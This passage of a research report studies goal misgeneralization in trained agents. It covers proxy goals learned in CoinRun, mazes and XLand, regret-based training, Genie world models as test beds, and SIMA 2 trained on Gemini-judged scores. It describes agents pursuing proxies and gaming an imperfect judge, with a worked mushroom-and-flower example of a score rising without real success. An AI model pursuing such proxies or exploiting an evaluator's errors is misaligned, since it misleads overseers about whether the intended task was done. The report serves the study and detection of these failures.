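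In the first maze, Langosco and colleagues also placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. The agent did better as the region grew, but kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A modest spread of positions was enough in CoinRun, perhaps because the agent passes the coin on its way to the end anyway, whereas reaching cheese in another part of a maze requires a different route from the start.

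Whether the second agent failed depends on what its designers wanted, since "yellow" and "line" described the training object equally well. It is also hard to generalise from this agent's preference for colour, because Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour when their maze agents also had to choose between unfamiliar objects.

Keys are useful only for opening chests, so half of the keys in the test levels were worthless. Keys may have become a proxy because the agent came across them more often than it earned a reward. Sometimes the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory at the edge of the screen. It already had those keys, so its behavior is closer to a heuristic of heading for anything that looks like a key than to a goal of owning keys.

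### Following the wrong partner

The experiment in which an agent followed a bad guide around coloured spheres, this report's first example of goal misgeneralization, is closer to XLand than any maze experiment. The agent moves through a simulated 3D world, 32 metres on each side in the tests, with generated obstacles and five spheres. It has to visit the spheres in an order that is random and that it doesn't know at the start of each episode.

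In training, the expert bot that showed the way could disappear partway through an episode, so the agent also had to remember the order. The agent received no reward for following the bot, but its training included predicting where the bot was, which may have made the agent pay more attention to the bot.

Shah and colleagues tested the trained agent with an expert, with a bot that moved randomly, and with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. They ran 100 random seeds for each. With the anti-expert, the agent did far worse than a random policy. The agent's input included its past reward, so it had the information to notice that it was visiting the wrong spheres. Like AdA, it had trained in a setting where early observations in an episode should change later behavior, but it kept following the anti-expert.

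Shah and colleagues count this agent among the failures they found "in the wild", meaning that nobody designed it to fail. It is therefore better evidence than CoinRun that such failures arise by themselves. The obstacles and the order of the spheres varied a great deal in training, but the partner's reliability never changed. The agent's developers suggested training with a wider range of partners. XLand had such a range, including idle, random and skilled co-players with many different goals, so "follow the other player" is unlikely to have survived there as a general proxy.

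Shah and colleagues also built a grid world to show that episode length can make a proxy correlate with the intended goal. The agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it without a shield. A shield destroys one monster and is used up. One agent trained in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around and shields were worth collecting. In 200-step episodes, it destroyed most of the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It still collected some apples, so its behaviour fell between the intended goal and the proxy "shields first". An agent trained in 100-step episodes had experienced periods with few monsters left, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained in 200-step episodes.

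### Goals that are stated only in part

None of the agents discussed so far received its goal as an input. *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn, Alex and Krueger, 2023) studied a simple environment in which the input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often could not explain why an agent chose one over another. They tried to explain these choices as implicit goal conditioning, in which subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues.

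Suppose an XLand agent was given only the goal "be near a sphere", but its reward depended on which sphere it was near. The agent might go to the purple sphere in dimly lit worlds and the yellow one in bright worlds, because the lighting happened to predict the reward in training. It would then be pursuing a goal h(g, w) that depends on the world w as well as the input g.

XLand's real goals leave no such gap, since the input lists every predicate that affects the agent's reward, but this doesn't rule out implicit conditioning entirely. If training rarely separates "see the purple sphere" from "be near the purple sphere", the network may not learn to treat the two inputs differently, and which one the agent does could depend on features of the world. An average over thousands of worlds would hide this. Researchers could test for it by holding the goal fixed and changing one feature at a time,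 such as the lighting or the distance to the sphere.

A model can also follow a pattern in its examples instead of a fully stated goal. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt describing a computer that evaluates expressions, asking for the values of any unknown variables and answering once it has them all. Ten worked examples followed, each with exactly two unknowns. The model handled one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. Under the prompt's description it should have answered immediately, but in every example a question had come before the answer. The experiment involved no reinforcement learning, and Gopher is now an old model, so the result shows only that stating a goal doesn't guarantee that a network will follow it.

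*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent in grid worlds. When a locked door blocked its way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless but still systematically influenced the agent's behaviour. As in Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent was attracted to a usually helpful object that it didn't need. But nobody controlled the training that tied keys to success for this agent, so the source of the attraction is harder to identify.

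### Predicting which proxy an agent will learn

Brown and Young tried to predict such preferences from an agent's training. They trained 12 agents to reach one object each, such as a red cross, and then retrained copies of them on a second object, which gave 96 more. They tested all 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. The preferences were fairly coherent. If each object gets a score for each agent, and the chance of choosing A over B is

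$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B))}},$$

then scores fitted to some pairs predict the more popular object in about 90% of the others.

In the researchers' model of how these scores arise, every colour and shape has a value, and an object's score is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on an object raises these values until their sum reaches a fixed level, and features that the network learns easily get most of the increase.

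For example, suppose the fixed level is 4 and shapes gain three times as much as colours. After training on a red cross, "cross" is worth 3 and "red" 1, so the agent should prefer a blue cross to a red ring 88% of the time. The agent then trains on a black cross. This object is already worth 3, so its score needs to rise by only 1, of which 0.75 goes to "cross" and 0.25 to "black". "Red" is still worth 1, so the agent should now choose a red ring over a black ring 68% of the time, even though the latest goal object was black.

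The trained agents showed both effects. Features of the first goal kept their value after retraining, and when the two goals shared a feature, the new feature gained less value. However, the order of the two goals explained only a small part of the overall variation. Each agent was trained with only one random seed, and all used the same type of network.

Self reward-play taught XLand's first two generations of agents to switch a goal on and off, and that habit could also have persisted in later generations. But each generation started with a new network and stopped imitating its teacher whenever the goal was satisfied, so an old goal would have been less likely to persist than in Brown and Young's retrained agents.

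### Training where the agent falls short

Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for a training method that finds distinguishing levels without anyone having to name the proxy. Their method selects levels by regret, which for a policy π in a level θ is

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

In the first section's example, the purple sphere is downstairs in 1% of worlds, so the agent that always goes upstairs falls only 0.9 short of the best average return. Its regret is 0 when the sphere is upstairs and 90 when it is downstairs. An adversary that picks the worlds with the highest regret would therefore give it only worlds with the sphere downstairs until it learned to approach the sphere there.

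The researchers prove one theorem about ordinary training and one about this alternative. On each distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy loses more than C. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Let all returns lie between 0 and 1, and let α and β be the shares of distinguishing levels during and after training. Suppose training returns some policy whose average return is within ε of the best.

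By the first theorem, if α ≤ ε, training may return a policy that is optimal for the proxy after training and loses more than βC of the true return. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most α on average in training, by the arithmetic in the previous section, so training may return it. The theorem does not show that this is likely.

The second theorem concerns a policy π whose highest regret in any level is within ε of the lowest that any policy can achieve. For every distribution Λ of levels,

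$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda) - \varepsilon.$$

An agent that sees the whole level could in principle act perfectly in each one, so the lowest achievable regret is zero. The regret of π is then at most ε everywhere, however rare distinguishing levels were to begin with. The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The adversary can choose any level that the agent will later face.
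- The adversary finds the distribution of levels with the highest regret. If it falls short, the guarantee weakens in proportion.
- The reward is correct in distinguishing levels too.
- The agent sees the whole level.

XLand's reward meets the third condition, but its agents see only what is in front of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the theorem to such agents by adding a term that can make the guarantee much weaker. Suppose the sphere is hidden in one of two rooms, and trying the wrong room first adds 30 steps. An agent does best against the adversary by choosing a room at random, which gives an average regret of 15 steps. Lowering its regret below 15 in other worlds doesn't improve its worst case, so it could waste up to 15 steps pursuing a proxy even when the sphere is in plain sight.

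The guarantee also covers only return, so an agent using heuristics that work in every level would satisfy it just as well as one that pursues the goal.

### What regret-based training achieved

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds modelled on Langosco and colleagues' environments. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner of a maze. In the second, it is usually on a dish. The third has 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

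The researchers compared random sampling of levels with two regret-based methods. One, a form of prioritized level replay, samples levels, keeps the 4,096 with the highest estimated regret and trains only on those. The other, ACCEL, also makes small changes to these levels to create similar ones. In the main experiments, these changes could not turn a level that doesn't distinguish the intended goal from the proxy into one that does.

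With random sampling, agents in the corner and key worlds pursued the proxy until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish world, about 1% was enough. At 1% in the corner world, every regret-based method produced agents that went for the cheese, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret did very well in all three worlds at every share above zero.

Exact regret requires knowing the best possible return, which the researchers calculated by solving each maze with a separate algorithm. A more realistic estimate uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level. In the key world, ACCEL did worse than random sampling when it used this estimate. The agent rarely achieved a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so its best return so far was low and the estimate greatly understated its regret.

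All the methods failed when distinguishing levels were too rare. If training contained none, the adversary had none to select, but ACCEL still succeeded if its changes to levels could move the cheese. The researchers also tested individual agents with the cheese in 122 positions in one maze. Some agents still failed to get the cheese in certain positions.

The share of distinguishing levels that an agent needs also depends on how easily the network learns the proxy. In the main experiments, the agent's input showed the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which made the proxy more conspicuous. When both appeared once, all methods, including random sampling, were fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels.

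### Selecting by regret, by score and by XLand's filter

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried choosing levels where the agent scored badly instead of levels with high regret, and training failed, even on levels where cheese and corner coincide. In the corner world, usually about 80% of the levels the adversary stored were unsolvable, compared with 18% of ordinary training levels. An agent learns nothing from a level where no policy can earn a reward. Stooke and colleagues had a similar reason for not judging XLand agents by their worst task, since results on impossible or extremely hard tasks would not show progress.

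XLand's filter avoids unsolvable tasks, but it can also reject the tasks that would correct a proxy. This example compares the three rules for an agent that always goes upstairs. Episodes last 900 steps, the agent's returns barely vary, and random actions earn no reward.

| World | Agent's return | Best return | Regret | Lowest score first | Highest regret first | XLand's filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
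| Sphere upstairs, short climb | 800 | 800 | 0 | Last | Joint last | Rejects as too easy |
| Sphere upstairs, long climb | 300 | 500 | 200 | Third | Second | Accepts |
| Sphere downstairs | 0 | 850 | 850 | Joint first | First | Rejects as too hard |
| Sphere walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 | Joint first | Joint last | Rejects as too hard |

Selecting worlds by regret puts the world that distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy first, if the estimate of the best possible return is accurate. If that estimate is the agent's best return so far, and the agent has never reached the sphere downstairs, both the estimate and the estimated regret are 0.

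AdA's curriculum favours tasks where the agent mispredicts its reward, so it might select the downstairs world for a while. But the agent could learn to predict that it will earn nothing there before it learns to approach the sphere, and the curriculum would then stop prioritising that task.

A high normalised score in DeepMind's evaluation doesn't rule out a proxy that the whole population shares, because the score compares each agent with other trained agents. Estimated regret has a similar weakness. Suppose the goal is to see the sphere without being near it, and every reference agent walks up to it and earns a reward of about 20. A new agent with the same proxy would get a normalised score of around 100%, even if a reward of 800 were possible.

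### From small environments to XLand

The specific proxies in these experiments probably don't carry over to XLand. CoinRun and the mazes had one fixed goal, so an agent could succeed without reading any goal. "Go right" and "go to the corner" would fail in most XLand tasks because the goals and object positions vary. A proxy in XLand would have to use the stated goal, and most of these experiments didn't test proxies that do.

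The shares of 1% to 10% don't carry over directly either. By the rough estimate in the previous section, goals that require seeing an object without being near it make up only about 0.01% of two-predicate options, far below the level at which random sampling worked in the grid worlds. But XLand's final generation trained for 200 billion steps, while the grid-world agents trained for 200 to 400 million. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended random sampling in the dish world to 1.5 billion steps. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the proxy after the first 200 million steps, roughly 200,000 of which were in such levels. With 0.01%, even 1.5 billion steps include only about 150,000 in such levels, so the failures at that share may partly reflect too little exposure. XLand's agents could have had about 20 million such steps, although the filter may have removed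 many of the tasks involved.

Variety in one feature doesn't compensate for a lack of it in another, and that finding does carry over. It held in CoinRun with both training algorithms, and in the 3D world with the partner bot. Shah and colleagues caution that many of their examples were designed to fail and so are weak evidence of how often failures occur. They propose varying features that were fixed in training and counting how many of these changes expose a wrong goal. In XLand, those features would include the physics, episode length and the fact that there was always a way out.

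Researchers could use XLand-MiniGrid, the open grid-world version, to test directly whether the number of tasks matters. They would show the agent its goal, such as "be near the blue pyramid", and make sure that in most training tasks no other object is blue. The agent could then do almost as well by reading only the colour in the goal and going to the object that matches it. A chosen share of distinguishing tasks would also contain a blue ball. Researchers would train agents on pools of a thousand, a hundred thousand and ten million tasks, testing shares of 0%, 0.01% and 1% at each pool size. If the number of tasks matters, agents trained on larger pools should choose the pyramid more often at the same share. If only the share matters, pool size should make little difference once the pool contains enough distinguishing tasks to prevent memorisation. The two CoinRun experiments, with 100,000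 and almost 100 million levels, suggest that even a very large pool doesn't help at a share of 0%.

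## How video models generate worlds for agents

Langosco and colleagues could expose the proxy goal in CoinRun because they controlled where the coin lay. Designers who use a video model give up much of that control for far more variety. Such a model is a world model, which predicts how an environment will change in response to actions. It also draws the environment frame by frame, so nobody has to write a simulator. The agent sends an action and receives an image, much as in XLand, but the model predicts the image instead of rendering it from stored object positions.

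### From key press to new frame

Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, trained the first of Google DeepMind's Genie models on about 30,000 hours of video of 2D platform games. The videos show what happened on screen but not which buttons the players pressed, so the model had to work out from the pictures what a player can do. It has three parts:

- The video tokenizer compresses each frame into tokens, each of which is one of 1,024 codes. The paper's training figures imply about 920 tokens per frame.
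- The latent action model infers actions. During training, its encoder sees the frames so far and the next one, and has to describe the change with one of only eight codes. A decoder then tries to reconstruct the next frame from the earlier frames and this code. Since the decoder can't see the next frame, the code has to carry what the past doesn't already reveal, such as which way the character moved.
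- The dynamics model, by far the largest part, predicts the tokens of the next frame from those of past frames and the action.

After training, the user's choice replaces the inferred action. Suppose the first picture shows a character in front of a gap, and the player has found out that code 3 makes it jump. (Players have to discover what each code does, as with an unfamiliar controller, but the meaning stays the same from world to world.) One step then works as follows:

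1. The tokenizer turns the picture into tokens.
2. The player chooses 3, and the model looks up the list of numbers that represents this action.
3. The dynamics model fills in the tokens of the next frame over 25 rounds. It picks them partly at random, so the same jump may turn out differently a second time.
4. The tokenizer's decoder turns the tokens into a picture of the character in mid-air.
5. The new frame joins the history, and the player chooses the next action.

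The landing looks right to the extent that the model has learned what such jumps look like. The program never calculates gravity or checks whether the character has reached the other side. Errors can also build up, because each predicted frame becomes part of the input for the next. Genie's memory holds 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video at the speed of its training clips. If a platform has been out of view for longer than that, the model has to generate it again from scratch.

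### Genie 2, Genie 3 and Genie 4

Later versions moved to 3D and became much faster. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) replaced the learned codes with a keyboard and mouse. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) announced the first version that runs in real time at full quality. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) presented the current model on 27 October 2026.

| Model | Starts from | Speed and resolution | Consistent play | Control | Stated limits |
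|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie | Image | About 1 frame per second, trained at 160 × 90 pixels | Memory of 16 frames | Eight learned actions | Short memory, unrealistic futures |
| Genie 2 | Image | 360p; real time only at reduced quality | Up to a minute, mostly 10–20 seconds in the examples | Keyboard and mouse | Generality and consistency need work |
| Genie 3 | Text | 24 frames per second, 720p | A few minutes, with visual memory of about one minute | Navigation, plus text prompts that change the world | Few direct actions, weak modelling of several agents |
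| Genie 4 | Text or image | Real time | One to two minutes, depending on the source | Keyboard, mouse and live text prompts | Details and objects drift, weak modelling of several agents |

These durations are approximate. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* reported that Genie 2 often began to hallucinate well before its one-minute limit. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that Genie 4 keeps scenes consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit, but Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists around one minute of continuous interaction. Even two minutes would be just enough for one XLand episode, and AdA's longest training episodes last four minutes.

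Forgetting used to be much more obvious. Willison (2024) noted that in Oasis, an imitation of Minecraft by other developers, looking straight up at the sky was enough to replace the world with a new one. Genie 4's failures are subtler. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collects examples that viewers spotted in the launch videos. A castle tower changes from square to round within about eleven seconds, and a motorcyclist who started without a helmet acquires one. These are casual observations rather than a controlled test, but Google DeepMind acknowledges that details and object permanence can drift, more noticeably in long runs, after several complex edits, or when the user moves around the scene.

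Genie 4 also relies on other models. Gemini Omni, a video generator, provides the basis for the world's appearance and behaviour. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a reasoning model, monitors the frames, breaks the goal in a prompt into steps and checks that each step has succeeded, according to the launch post quoted in Deutscher's *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (2026).

This guidance could spoil a test of an agent's goals. Parker-Holder and Fruchter stress that Genie 3 has no information about the agent's goal and only simulates the results of the agent's actions. In Genie 4, if the tester's prompt says a robot picks up the purple sphere, Gemini will try to make that happen, whatever the agent controlling the robot is trying to do. In one of Google DeepMind's robotics experiments, Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions. A video made this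 way can show a robot completing a task even if no robot policy could do so. A tester should therefore describe the world to Genie 4 but give the goal only to the agent.

### Procedural and generated worlds

XLand and the Genie models both provide a huge number of worlds, but they differ in almost everything that matters for testing goals:

| | XLand | Generated world |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Layouts, a few colours and shapes, goals and co-players | Almost anything that a prompt can describe |
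| What stays the same | Physics, controls and vocabulary | Whatever the model tends to draw unless told otherwise |
| What determines the next moment | Programmed rules applied to the exact state | A prediction from past frames, actions and prompts |
| What happens to objects out of view | The simulator keeps their positions | The model has to draw them again |
| Who sets the goal | An algorithm, using a fixed grammar | A person or another model |
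| Who decides whether it holds | The simulator, at every step | A person or another model, from the video |

Generated worlds have the advantage of variety, with settings as different as a snowfield and a crowded railway station. By Rohin Shah's rule of thumb, XLand's agents should struggle with new physics or new kinds of object, because neither varied in training. Text prompts can also create distinguishing tasks. For instance, a tester could make an object appear behind the agent halfway through an episode to see whether the agent changes course. A tester could also start two episodes from the same image with different goals, which would repeat the logic of XLand's two cube probes without anyone having to build the setting.

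XLand's designers know exactly which features they varied, so they can list every predicate and count how many goals would expose a given proxy. Nobody can make such a list for a generated world, because the model fills in details that the prompt leaves out. If the prompt describes a purple sphere in a courtyard but not its position, the model might put the sphere on a pedestal nearly every time.

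A tester who suspects this can check a sample of generated courtyards. If the sphere is on a pedestal in all 300 courtyards sampled, the tester can be about 95% confident that it is elsewhere in fewer than 1% of the courtyards the model generates. Judging by the grid-world experiments, ordinary training would often fail to remove the proxy "go to the pedestal" with so few exceptions. However, someone has to think of the pedestal first, and a person or another model has to inspect the 300 courtyards.

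### Correlations from the training video

In XLand, a random code determines whether purple spheres tend to lie on high or low ground. A video model instead reproduces regularities in its training videos. Platform games usually run from left to right, so a model trained on them probably puts new ground, and the things worth reaching, mostly on the right. An agent trained in such worlds could, like the CoinRun agents, learn to go right whatever its stated goal, even if no designer had chosen to put those things there.

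Two outtakes that Parker-Holder and colleagues published with Genie 2 show a related problem. In one, a ghost appears in a garden although the player is doing nothing. In the other, a character on a snowboard "prefers parkour over snowboarding". If an agent had been told to snowboard down the slope, a viewer would see the character abandon that goal for another, although the agent may have pressed the right keys throughout. The apparent preference would come from the world model, which may have been trained on many more videos of characters running and jumping than snowboarding.

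To tell the agent's mistakes from the video model's, a tester needs the agent's recorded actions as well as the video. The tester could also replay the same actions from the same first image several times. If the character wanders off in some replays and not in others, the agent's choices can't explain the difference, because they were identical.

### Judging success from the picture

XLand's simulator uses exact positions to check whether the agent is within a metre of the purple sphere, but a generated video provides no positions to compare. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) makes the same point about robot simulators, which also use spatial information to test for success.

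The simplest substitute is a person who judges the video, but this is slow. *WorldGym* (2025) gives a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, selected frames and the task description, and asks whether the robot completed the task. *WorldArena* (2026) has such a model compare the generated video with a recording of the task done correctly. The recording provides a firmer basis for judging, but the method only works where one exists. *WorldArena 2.0* also tests a small network trained to predict success, and a measure of how closely a frame resembles a picture of the goal.

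One verdict per episode also gives less information than XLand's reward. An agent that stayed near the sphere for 800 steps may get the same verdict as one that arrived at the end. If the goal is to see the sphere without being near it, a judge would have to estimate from a few pictures whether the distance was 0.9 or 1.1 metres.

*World-Gymnast* (2026) takes a majority vote over five judgments of the same video. If each judgment were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the vote would be wrong in only 0.9% of cases. But a misleading video could make all five wrong together. If that happened in 10% of episodes, the vote would be wrong as often as a single judgment.

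A rare proxy can be hard to detect even with a fairly accurate judge. Suppose an agent pursues the stated goal and succeeds in 980 of 1,000 episodes, but pursues a proxy and fails in the other 20. The judge correctly flags 90% of the failures but also marks 5% of the successes as failures. Of the 67 episodes it flags, 18 are real failures and 49 are mistakes. A researcher looking for a pattern in these episodes would mostly be studying the judge's errors.

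*Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) separates two sources of error. The judge may misread the video, or the video may show an outcome that would not have happened in the original simulator. If a robot's gripper would miss a cube in the simulator but the world model shows it holding the cube, even a perfect judge will report a success.

Comparisons with ordinary simulators check for both kinds of error at once. *RoboScape* (2025) saved a robot policy at various stages of its training on a lifting task and ran each version 100 times in the simulator and 100 times in a generated world, where people judged the results. The correlation between the two sets of success rates was 0.953, which is high enough to rank these versions quite reliably. The rates themselves could still differ, because success rates of 20%, 30% and 40% in the generated world would correlate perfectly with 40%, 60% and 80% in the simulator.

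The comparison is also between versions of a single policy, which presumably differ mainly in skill. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that agreement depends on the policies one tests, and that a world model may misjudge a policy that visits new states or exploits an error in the model. Tests of goals face this difficulty because they look for equally skilled agents that behave differently in unusual situations.

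Judges have improved, but mostly at recognising what happens in a video. *Adapting Vision-Language Models for Evaluating World Models* (2025) reports close agreement with people on recognising actions and characters. It does not cover reasoning about goals and causes, which a judge would need to explain why an agent went upstairs.

Future systems might bring back something like a simulator's state. According to Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026), Google's Tejas Kulkarni expects hybrid world models in which Gemini writes code and text while Genie turns them into a simulation. If the code tracked the sphere's position, a program could once again check the goal. The tester would still have to check that the picture the agent sees matches the code.

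### Measuring control, physics and memory

A generated world is less likely to mislead a tester if it responds well to actions, obeys physical laws and preserves its objects. *WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui et al., 2026) measured all three in more than ten models, using over 1,000 test cases with 10 to 60 seconds of continuous keyboard control.

To measure control, they estimate the camera's movement from the video and compare it with the keys pressed. If the command is "forward" but the camera also turns right, the result counts as a failure under the strict score and a success under the partial score. The difference matters because a model can fail to respond to one key press and overcorrect on the next, so that the overall path looks fine. No model was reliable in every respect. Memory deteriorated most sharply as runs got longer. Some models also let the camera or character pass through solid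 obstacles.

Xu and colleagues score these dimensions separately because a model can do well on one and badly on another. For example, it may follow every command correctly but produce frames that become incoherent after hundreds of steps. A world could also look convincing while the agent has only loose control over it. That would be a problem for a test of goals, because a viewer would tend to blame the agent for movements it didn't choose.

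*MIND* (2026) similarly found that giving models a longer history improved their memory scores by more than 4%, but their control over actions still deteriorated. Longer memory alone will therefore not make generated worlds suitable for testing agents.

Memory is also hard to measure, because a model may reproduce a view it has already shown without having a usable record of where things are. *SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes returning to an old view from seeing the same place from a new position, as when the camera moves forward from A to B and then turns around to look back towards A. New views were generally harder for the models, but an agent that searches a room and comes back by another route needs them to be right.

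Si and colleagues tested Genie 3 only in complete interactions, for which the evidence is weaker. They used 15 cases for each type of camera movement, and the judge was Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same model that guides Genie 4. *LongWM-Bench* (2026) reports that most existing tests stop at around 60 seconds, so they don't show what happens over longer periods with repeated visits.

### When the world changes its mind about the sphere

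Two agents in a generated world might both pursue the goal of reaching the purple sphere, and succeed in 90% of the episodes where it still exists. The first walks straight towards it. The second looks around first, so the sphere is out of view for longer and disappears more often. If the sphere survives in 95 of 100 episodes for the first agent and in 70 for the second, the first reaches it about 86 times and the second 63 times. The second agent looks much less faithful to its goal, although 30 of its 37 failures happened because the sphere had disappeared.

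Dropping the episodes in which the sphere vanished would fix this example, since both agents would score 90%. In practice, the remaining episodes may not be typical. If the sphere tends to survive when the agent keeps it in view, they will contain few searches, which are often the most informative part of a test.

Drift can also make an unfaithful agent look faithful. Suppose the tester puts the sphere downstairs to expose an agent with the proxy goal "be on the upper floor". The agent climbs the ramp, and the sphere passes out of view. If the world model has learned from games that valuable objects usually lie on platforms, it may draw a purple sphere upstairs. A judge who sees the agent next to that sphere will record a success, and the test will miss the proxy goal.

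Short episodes that keep the relevant objects in view reduce these risks, as does a second judge that checks only whether the objects have stayed the same. Researchers could also build some of the test worlds in an ordinary simulator, use a picture of each as the first frame of a generated version, and run the agent in both. If the agent reaches the sphere in the simulator but not in the generated copy, it may have failed because the copy looked different or because the generated world changed during the run. To help tell these explanations apart, researchers could add a third run in which the simulator keeps the exact state and a video model changes only how it looks.

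## What agents did in generated worlds

Researchers use generated worlds both to train agents and to test trained ones. Errors in the world model affect these uses differently. A sphere that vanishes during a test makes the result of that episode wrong. If spheres often vanish during training, the agent may learn a habit that suits the faulty world, such as never looking away from its target, and keep it in other worlds.

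### SIMA 2 and its scores in games

Google DeepMind has done both with SIMA 2, an agent for 3D games that it presented in November 2025. Its core is a small, fast version of Gemini, Google's language model. SIMA 2 sees the screen, receives an instruction such as "find a campfire", and plays with a virtual keyboard and mouse. It can also write down its reasoning and talk to the user.

According to the SIMA Team's technical report *SIMA 2* (2025), most of the gameplay data came from people playing seven commercial games and three research environments. Some players followed live instructions from a partner, while others played freely and described afterwards what they had done. For a small set of successful recordings, the larger Gemini Pro wrote reasoning and dialogue to match the player's actions. SIMA 2 learned to imitate this data, then trained by reinforcement learning on further tasks.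 Each task consisted of a saved game state, an instruction, and a program that checks for success. The team asked people to suggest several tasks for each state, so an agent that ignored the instruction and always did the same thing would have lost reward.

SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025) gives the average success rates in the training games. The rest of this table comes from the technical report:

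| Where | SIMA 2 | SIMA 1 (2024) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | 65% | 31% | 71%, experienced players |
| ASKA, an unseen game | "Over 10%" above SIMA 1 | Only the most basic tasks | 32% on 25 tasks, first attempts |
| MineDojo, a set of Minecraft tasks, also unseen | "Over 10%" above SIMA 1; success in 26 of 50 kinds of task | Success in 2 of 50 kinds | 19% on 16 tasks, first attempts |
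| Genie 3 worlds, before any practice there | Examples only | None given | None given |

The comparison with experienced players flatters SIMA 2 a little. Some tasks lasted only three seconds, and people did better without the time limits.

The tests are stricter than XLand's participation metric, which an agent could satisfy with one lucky step. Most commercial games don't expose their internal state, so a program checks the screen for text that indicates success. For many tasks, the text has to stay there for several seconds. Some tasks also limit how much the agent may do after succeeding, which shows whether it recognises that it has finished.

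SIMA 2's written reasoning may not be direct evidence of a goal. When a user told it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it wrote that this meant the red house down the street, and went there. Training taught it to produce words and actions that fit together, so the words might accompany the choice without causing it. Researchers could test this by changing "red" to "blue" in the reasoning and seeing which house the agent goes to.

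### Two unseen games

ASKA is a Viking survival game that first came out in June 2024, so Gemini had probably learned little about it. It had probably learned much more about Minecraft, because the internet is full of material about that game. The team wanted to see whether SIMA 2 could use what Gemini already knew.

The figure of 26 kinds of Minecraft task is hard to interpret by itself. Each kind came in 15 random versions, and if one success was enough for a kind to count, the figure is a very lenient measure. The "over 10%", presumably in percentage points, is more informative. It means that SIMA 2 succeeded in more than a tenth of the tasks in each game.

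First-time players didn't do very well either. The team counted only their first attempts, because people learn a game's mechanics within two or three tasks. It also warns against comparing the percentages directly, since people more often ran out of time while the agent more often explored badly. Success rates can't show how many of SIMA 2's failures involved a wrong goal, because an agent fails whether it heads for the wrong object or searches in the wrong place.

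### Practice in worlds from Genie 3

The SIMA Team first tried SIMA 2 in Genie 3 worlds without any practice there. The team generated photorealistic towns and landscapes and asked the agent to go to particular places. It reports that the agent did well, especially at navigation, but gives examples rather than a success rate. Google DeepMind claims in its announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), that the agent could orient itself, understand instructions and take meaningful steps towards goals.

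The only measurements in Genie 3 come from a second experiment, in which SIMA 2 trained on its own experience:

1. One Gemini model looks at the scene and proposes a task that the agent can probably manage.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives it a score from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as a success.
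4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts and starts again.

The team tested this first in ASKA. On a fixed set of tasks, the original agent succeeded at fewer than a quarter. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average was higher than that of people with hours of experience. In a separate run, Gemini also chose the tasks. The resulting agent built a shelter within an hour, with a person telling it what to do next, and got much further than the original. This second result is stronger evidence of skill, because whether a shelter exists in the game doesn't depend on Gemini's scoring.

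SIMA 2 practised in urban worlds generated by Genie 3, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. The team then tested it in natural worlds, on tasks such as going to a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks, so the improvement carried over to quite different surroundings.

But here Gemini's scores were both the training signal and the measure of success. Suppose the scoring model tends to mistake red flowers for mushrooms. It gives 90 points to an attempt that ends at the mushroom, 80 to one that ends at a flower and 20 to one that ends at neither. Of 100 attempts before training, 30 end at the mushroom, 30 at a flower and 40 at neither, so the average score is 59. If training teaches the agent to go to the nearest red thing, 30 attempts might end at the mushroom and 70 at a flower. The average would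 then rise to 83, although the agent would reach the mushroom no more often than before.

That would be goal misspecification, which XLand's exact reward rules out. People could check for it by judging a mix of attempts from before and after training without knowing which are which. The SIMA Team already had five people rate each video in some of its other tests.

The risk is greater when an agent grades itself. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) tests such methods with Gemma-4-31B, which attempts a task, judges its own progress and saves the attempts it considers successful for later training. A model that can't tell a flower from a mushroom would count attempts that confuse the two as successes and save them for training.

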